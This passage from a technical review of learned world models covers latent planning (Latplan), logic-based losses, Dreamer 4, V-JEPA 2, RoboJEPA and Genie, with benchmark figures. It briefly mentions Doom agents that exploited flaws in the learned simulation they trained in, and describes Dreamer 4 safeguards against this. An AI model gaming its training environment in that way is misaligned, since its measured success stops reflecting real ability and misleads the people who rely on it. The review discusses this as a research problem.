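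The planner needs two things for each action: its preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and its effects. Suppose the code is 0011 before a move and 0101 after it. Numbering the bits z₀ to z₃, we get:

- Preconditions: not z₀, not z₁, z₂, z₃
- Effects: z₁ becomes true, z₂ becomes false

If s is the set of true statements, the action produces

s′ = (s \ DEL) ∪ ADD

where DEL is the set of statements the action makes false and ADD the set it makes true. Here s is {z₂, z₃}. Removing z₂ and adding z₁ gives {z₁, z₃}, which is 0101.

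A planner with only such rules can do no more than replay recorded moves. Asai and Fukunaga therefore included a second network, which sorts moves into a limited number of actions. Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021), in a longer paper also called *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, describe a later version that predicts each action's effects without access to the current state:

z′ = round(m(z) + e(a))

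Here m is an increasing function and e(a) is a list of numbers for action a. This form means that an action always switches a given bit on, always switches it off, or always leaves it alone. Asai and colleagues find an action's effects by applying it to a code of all zeros and noting which bits switch on, then applying it to a code of all ones and noting which switch off. They learn preconditions in the same way, by predicting backwards in time.

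The encoder trains together with these rules, so training favors codes that make the rules simple. For example, eight states can be placed at the corners of a cube, with moves along the 12 edges. If each direction has its own bit, three kinds of change describe every move, ignoring which way it goes. Asai and colleagues needed nine kinds when the same codes were shuffled among the corners. Training the encoder and rules together therefore compresses the rules for change as well as the pictures.

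The researchers tested Latplan on 280 problems, including sliding-tile puzzles and stacks of blocks. With its best search method, the planner found 270 plans, of which 256 worked. The other 14 followed logically from the learned rules but failed in the puzzle itself. With an earlier, cruder way of finding preconditions, 213 plans worked. The researchers chose the settings for each puzzle by the number of working plans, which inflates both totals.

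Latplan also assumes that each picture shows the whole state, that actions are deterministic, and that the training pictures sample the possible moves evenly. Adding one block to a scene requires retraining from scratch. Its success rate was low on a Towers of Hanoi puzzle with only 256 states, perhaps because some arrangements were rare in the training pictures.

### Unstable symbols

Latplan's codes have spare bits that the decoder learns to ignore. Reconstruction doesn't reveal the problem this causes for logical planning. An ignored bit can change at random when the encoder processes the same picture twice, or when the picture contains a little noise. Three such bits can give one arrangement of tiles eight different codes. The planner treats these as eight different states, and it may find no path to the goal because its rules reach only one of them.

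The cause is the usual penalty in the autoencoder. For a bit that is true with probability q, the penalty is

q ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε))

which is zero when q = ε. The standard choice is ε = 0.5, so any bit that the decoder doesn't need drifts towards a coin flip. Asai and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and removed the random draw after training. An unneeded bit then drifts towards 0.1, which rounds to false every time.

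Reconstruction was about equally good with both values, but planning worked better with the stable version. It left the planner with a disconnected set of states much less often, and the number of working plans rose from 248 to 256 with the newer preconditions and from 188 to 213 with the older ones.

### Turning a formula into a loss

Latplan learns its rules, but sometimes people already know a rule and want a network to respect it. Logic tensor networks, which Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016, turn the rule into part of the loss. A network gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and ordinary arithmetic replaces the logical connectives. Take the rule that a car that brakes hard on a wet road will skid:

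for every situation x: wet(x) and brakes(x) → skids(x)

In one common version, "and" becomes multiplication, and "a implies b" becomes 1 − a + ab. The loss is the amount by which the rule falls short of being fully true:

1 − (1 − a + ab) = a(1 − b)

Suppose the network gives "wet" 0.9, "brakes" 0.8 and "skids" 0.25. Then a is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the loss is 0.72 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.54. Averaging this loss over many situations approximates "for every". Each step is differentiable, so ordinary training can reduce the loss.

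Training can satisfy the rule by raising "skids", as intended, or by lowering "wet". A network that never recognises a wet road will always satisfy it. Logic preserves truth from premises to conclusions but can't make the premises true, so it helps only if the symbols already refer to the right things. Emanuele Marconato and colleagues studied such failures, called reasoning shortcuts, in 2023. For example, suppose a network learns to read digits from pairs of pictures labelled with their sums. If every pair contains a 0 and a 1, the network can read each 0 as a 1 and each 1 as a 0 and still get every sum right.

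The rules can also be learned by ordinary training. In 2018, Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette did this by giving every candidate rule a weight and drawing conclusions from all the rules in proportion to their weights. Training raises the weights of rules whose conclusions match the examples. The number of candidate rules grows very quickly with the number of symbols, which limits the method to small problems.

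Recent work uses vision-language models to supply the symbols. *VisualPredicator* (2024), by Yichao Liang and colleagues, represents each symbol as a short Python function that can query such a model, for instance to check whether a cup is upright. *From Pixels to Predicates*, by Ashay Athalye and colleagues, uses the model to propose many candidate symbols and judge whether they hold in images, then keeps a small set that supports planning. Using these models makes the symbols much more likely to correspond to human concepts. But those concepts come from the models' training on human text and images, not from compressing the agent's own experience, and a wrong answer about the cup still leads to a wrong plan.

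### The bitter lesson

In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton argued that researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building in their own understanding of a problem. This helps at first but later holds back progress, and general methods that use more computation eventually do better. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. World models fit this pattern in one respect, the range of tasks they can handle. Dreamer, which has no built-in objects or physical laws, handled more than 150 tasks with one configuration. None of the structured systems described here has comparable breadth, and most started from puzzles, object lists or written rules.

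Rodney Brooks replied in the same year that the winning networks also contain human design. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same filter everywhere in a picture because people knew that an object stays the same when it moves. The question is then how much structure to build in. The evidence on orbits and on Saanum and colleagues' penalty favours small, general assumptions that a model can partly override.

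Defenders can also say that much of the structure no longer comes from human experts. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) has language models write programs for the physics of pushing a block. Plans made with the first programs succeeded only about a fifth of the time, mainly because the programs modeled contact between objects incorrectly. Success rose to 80 to 82% with a contact solver that a language model had also written and that had passed a check, compared with 70.4% for a version the researchers assembled by hand. This fits Sutton's lesson, even within the structured approach, because the general learner wrote better rules than people did.

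Structure also has practical benefits that a score doesn't measure. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) emphasises that people can inspect a program, rerun it exactly and test it separately from the model that wrote it. Designers can also combine approaches, using exact rules where they are available and learning for the rest. In *Code World Model* (2026), a program keeps track of the state of the world and a learned video model draws it.

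The best argument for built-in structure is that more data has not always replaced it. Kang and colleagues' video networks still failed to predict motion at unfamiliar speeds after training on three million videos, whereas a correct program works at any speed. But Sutton's argument is about the long run, and those networks had only a few hundred million parameters.

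## Evidence from large systems

The largest world models have billions of parameters, and some of their encoders have trained on more than a million hours of video. Their scale makes them a better test of Sutton's lesson than the small networks in Kang and colleagues' study. But their builders mostly wanted to learn what a large model can do rather than what its latent code contains, so a success usually has several possible explanations.

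### Learning Minecraft from recordings

Dreamer 4, released in September 2025, never plays the game while it learns. Hafner and colleagues trained it on 2,541 hours of Minecraft that hired players had recorded, together with their mouse and keyboard actions. Training has three phases:

1. An autoencoder learns to rebuild frames with up to 90% of their patches missing. It turns each frame of 691,200 numbers into a code of 8,192. A transformer then learns to predict the next codes from earlier codes and actions.
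2. The transformer also learns to predict the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace.
3. Reinforcement learning improves the choice of actions, using only sequences that the frozen transformer generates.

The transformer produces each new code in four steps, starting from noise. To train it, Hafner and colleagues mix the true code z with noise,

z̃ = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × z

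and the transformer has to recover z. The number τ varies from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise).

Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agents learned to exploit flaws in the learned simulation they trained in, and several features of Dreamer 4 make this harder. The agent starts practice from recorded situations, and a penalty keeps its choices close to those it learned by imitation. The part of the network that predicts the future doesn't receive the agent's current task, so the task "mine a diamond" can't make diamonds more likely to appear in its predictions.

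Each agent then played 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes in new worlds. The table shows how often the agents obtained three items, each harder to get than the last. Gemma 3 is a Google model for text and images.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
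| Dreamer 4, with practice inside the model | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Before any practice, the agent that started from the world model had a 16.9% success rate for the iron pickaxe, compared with 0.6% for the agent that started from scratch. The transformer had therefore learned something from predicting video that was useful for choosing actions. Some of the gain may come from extra data, because the world model trained on all the recordings, while the agent that started from scratch trained only on stretches in which a player completed one of the tasks.

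Dreamer 4 found diamonds, a task that takes more than 20,000 actions, in seven of 1,000 episodes. It was the first agent to do so after training only on recordings. But a fixed list of subtasks guided it from mining ten logs, through crafting planks and tools, to mining diamonds, so it did not have to work out the order of the steps.

Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside several Minecraft world models and attempt 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14 of them in Dreamer 4, five in the large version of a model called Oasis and none in one called Lucid. In Oasis, large structures that nobody had built appeared after the player placed a few blocks. This test is better evidence than a recorded video because the player chooses the actions. It also exposed gaps in Dreamer 4, which its makers call "far from a full clone of the game." Its memory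 covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and it sometimes changes the items in the player's inventory.

### Learning what the controls do

Most video doesn't come with a record of anyone's actions. To find out how many action labels Dreamer 4 needs, Hafner and colleagues trained it on all the video but supplied the actions for only part of it. They scored its predictions on a scale from 0%, for a model trained without any actions, to 100%, for one trained with all of them:

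relative score = (score − score without actions) / (score with all actions − score without actions)

With 10 hours of actions, the model reached 53% on a measure based on squared pixel error and 75% on one that compares local structure. With 100 hours, it reached 85% and 100%. It had evidently learned most of what it needed from the video alone.

In a second test, the model trained on video of the whole game but received actions only for the Overworld, a landscape of forests, deserts and oceans. Hafner and colleagues then tested it in the Nether and the End, two regions with different terrain, blocks and colours. It scored 76% and 80% on the same two measures. The model had therefore learned a concept useful to an agent, because it had separated the effects of the controls from the look of the scene.

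Both tests covered only 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds of play. In that time, the main effects of an action are probably to turn the view or move the player, which are much the same everywhere in the game. The model also needed video of the unfamiliar regions. When Hafner and colleagues left out the Nether videos, it predicted scenes there poorly.

### V-JEPA 2 in new laboratories

V-JEPA 2 also learned first from video and then from actions, but without a decoder and for use on real robots. Assran and colleagues trained its encoder on more than a million hours of partly curated video, without any actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, which had no rewards or success labels. They called the combined model V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

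Like LeWorldModel, the robot plans towards the code of a goal picture. It carries out the first action, then plans again. The table gives average success rates in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. Octo, the comparison model, maps pictures directly to actions. It had already trained on more than a million robot recordings when Assran and colleagues trained it further on the collection that supplied V-JEPA 2-AC's 62 hours of training data.

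| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Carry a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Carry a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The encoder was frozen before the robot training began, so whatever its code contains about hands and objects came from ordinary video and images. The code must represent their positions well enough for distances between codes to guide a robot arm. Octo scored lower, but the two systems also differ in training data, architecture and method of choosing actions, so latent prediction may not be the reason.

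The rates are rough, since a result of 65% in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%. The robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one, although the pick-and-place task includes a grasp. This could be due to chance or to the two extra pictures the robot received for pick-and-place, one of the object in its grip and one of the object near its destination.

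Assran and colleagues also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with a version of Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. Cosmos never placed an object successfully, while V-JEPA 2-AC placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%. Part of this gap may come from a weaker search, since Cosmos compared only a tenth as many plans. Even so, planning with Cosmos took four minutes per action, against 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites more direct evidence from a probing study, in which prediction rather than reconstruction made video models' codes informative about actions.

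V-JEPA 2-AC is sensitive to the camera's position. The robot's actions are movements relative to its base, but the base is often out of view, so the model has to infer from the picture which way each movement will go. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked for all their experiments. A model with a general concept of direction would depend less on the viewpoint. In one example, the action the model rated best pointed in the right direction but was only about half as long as the correct one.

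### Larger predictors on a fixed code

In October 2026, Meta published a successor, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026). *RoboJEPA* trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on top of one frozen encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, using 6,692 hours of activity from 12 types of robot. Because every predictor used the same encoder's latent representations, this is close to a controlled experiment on predictor size and amount of training.

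The forecast error on new scenes followed the curve

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, E is the error that remains however much computing power goes in, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the two larger ones to within about 0.001. For real robots, it gives an error of roughly 0.3 at 10²⁰ operations and 0.23 at 10²², with a floor of about 0.22. Further training on the same data would therefore bring little improvement.

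In simulated kitchens, different skills appeared at different amounts of training:

| Skill | Operations needed |
|---|---|
| Moving the hand to a position | about 10²⁰ |
| Moving while holding an object | about 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Reaching around an obstacle | 10²¹ to 10²² |
| Pushing an object towards a target | about 10²² |

The larger predictors succeeded with the same code as the smaller ones, so missing information in the code can't explain why the smaller ones failed. Probing the encoder would give the same result for all of them, so it couldn't distinguish a model that can push objects from one that can't. The encoder still matters, though, as Zholus and colleagues found early in the project that predictors built on the older V-JEPA 2 encoder did not improve predictably with scale.

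Lower forecast error was not enough for planning around obstacles either. When the models trained on forecasts of only two steps, smaller models often beat larger ones on the obstacle task. Performance did not improve steadily with training until Zholus and colleagues extended the forecasts to ten steps in the last phase. They also raised the image resolution in that phase, so the longer forecasts may not explain all of the improvement.

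On a real robot arm, success at grasping rose from 30% with the smallest predictor to 67% with the largest, and success at lifting from 2% to 50%. Success at placing an object rose less, from 17% to 27%, and peaked at 31% with the 2-billion-parameter model. π₀.₅, a model that follows written instructions, placed objects in 53% of trials but never completed a lift. Zholus and colleagues suspect that words such as "lift" were rare in π₀.₅'s robot training data, a problem that doesn't affect a planner given a picture of its goal.

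### Worlds that people can walk through

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a scene from a written description or a picture and let the user move through it. Genie 3, from 2025, kept scenes consistent for about a minute. Genie 4 can do so for up to two minutes, according to gen-ai.news' *Google’s Genie 4 world model adds audio, more realistic worlds* (2026). Google announced Genie 4 in October 2026. In November, it opened the model to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026).

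These worlds could give agents endless places to practise. In November 2025 Google DeepMind reported that SIMA 2, its video-game agent, had improved by practising in worlds that Genie 3 generated. But, as with the cheating Doom agents, improvement inside a generated world doesn't show that the agent has learned anything true.

Genie 3's controls also limit what an agent can learn in its worlds. Hafner and colleagues could not include it in their Minecraft comparison because it offered only camera movements and one general "interact" button. An agent can practise navigating with these controls, but not the detailed handling of tools and materials that Minecraft requires.

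Genie 4's consistency is also weak evidence about its latent code. *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini models plan in the background to keep the simulation from contradicting itself. If a house is still there when the user looks back, that consistency may come from the video model or from Gemini. Longer sessions still produce visible errors.

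### Why convincing video is weak evidence

Suppose every driver in a set of recordings brakes before a sharp bend. A world model trained on them could ignore the pedals and learn only that cars slow down at bends. Its videos would look realistic and match new recordings of the same drivers. The error would appear only when someone pressed the accelerator at a bend and the simulated car slowed down anyway. A planner would have to compare such actions, and the model's forecasts would be wrong for most of them.

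Common measures of video quality share this weakness. Hafner and colleagues used one that compares the statistics of generated and real clips. The clips were 16 frames long, so the score would hardly change if a building vanished and returned a minute later as something else. When they added memory slots to the transformer, the score did not improve, although the videos looked more consistent over time.

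A decoder can also make a code look better than it is. To visualise RoboJEPA's forecasts, Zholus and colleagues trained a separate video generator that receives a code for only one frame in four and fills in the three in between. Smooth motion in these videos therefore comes partly from the generator. The videos are still useful for comparing predictors, because every predictor used the same generator. The small predictors' videos blurred the contact between gripper and object, but the large predictors' videos did not.

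Kang and colleagues could measure errors in the speeds of their simulated balls because they knew the correct values, which are rarely available for real-world video.

### Money and secrecy

Yann LeCun left Meta in December 2025 to start AMI Labs, a company built on latent prediction. It sought €500 million at a €3 billion valuation before launching a product, according to Introl's *World Models Race 2026*. In April 2026, Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent each released a world model within two weeks, according to Olson's *ChatGPT and Claude?* (2026).

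TechCrunch reported in September 2026 that world-model companies disclose little. Zholus and colleagues encountered this lack of disclosure with Wayve, a self-driving company whose world models have grown to billions of parameters. Wayve has not published technical details of any version after GAIA-2 (2025).

Because of secrecy, outsiders can't run most of the tests that could show whether a latent code is true. They can't probe or edit a code they have no access to, and they can't tell whether a scene is new to the model without knowing what it trained on. If a generated glass breaks correctly, the model may have learned how glass behaves, or its training data may have contained thousands of similar glasses. Companies also have a commercial reason to publish their successes but not their failures. Some companies have been less secretive. Tencent made its model open source, and Meta released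 RoboJEPA's trained models and source code.

### Too many differences at once

Published research also relies on selected demonstrations. *D-JEPA* (2026) illustrates its planning method with grasps that succeeded where an ordinary latent planner failed from the same starting state. The shared starting state makes each comparison fair, but a few examples can't show how often the method helps.

A striking behaviour can also have little to do with a model's knowledge of physics. After a failed grasp, the robot in *VLA-JEPA* (2026) could open its gripper and try again, while robots running two rival models did not. The researchers credit the training videos of people, which include repeated grasps, and say that trying again mainly requires knowing when to do so, not more knowledge of how objects move. Confirming that the videos were the cause would require training the same model without them.

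Comparing successive systems is even harder. RoboJEPA closely follows V-JEPA 2-AC's design, but the two tests differed in almost every other respect:

| | V-JEPA 2-AC | Largest RoboJEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | V-JEPA 2 | V-JEPA 2.1 |
| Predictor | 300 million parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| Robot data | under 62 hours, one type of robot | 6,692 hours, 12 types |
| Cameras | one | two |
| Goal pictures for placing an object | three | one |
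| Success at placing an object | 65 to 80% | 27% |

The newer model had to plan the whole task from a picture of the final result, so its lower score doesn't mean it learned less. A higher score could equally have come from the encoder, the predictor, the data or the second camera. Dreamer 4 differs from Dreamer 3 in a similar number of ways, including its data, architecture, training objective and game controls.

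Some large systems have been studied with controlled comparisons. Hafner and colleagues trained a version of Dreamer 4 to predict the difference between the true code and the noise, instead of the code itself. The distance between its videos and real ones was more than twice as large as when the model predicted the code (124 against 57). This comparison measured video quality, not the content of the code. Testing whether reconstruction or latent prediction gives a truer code at this scale would require training two large models on the same data. Such tests are rare partly because they are expensive. Zholus and colleagues, for example, changed the forecast length only in the last phase of training because retraining every model from scratch would have cost too much.
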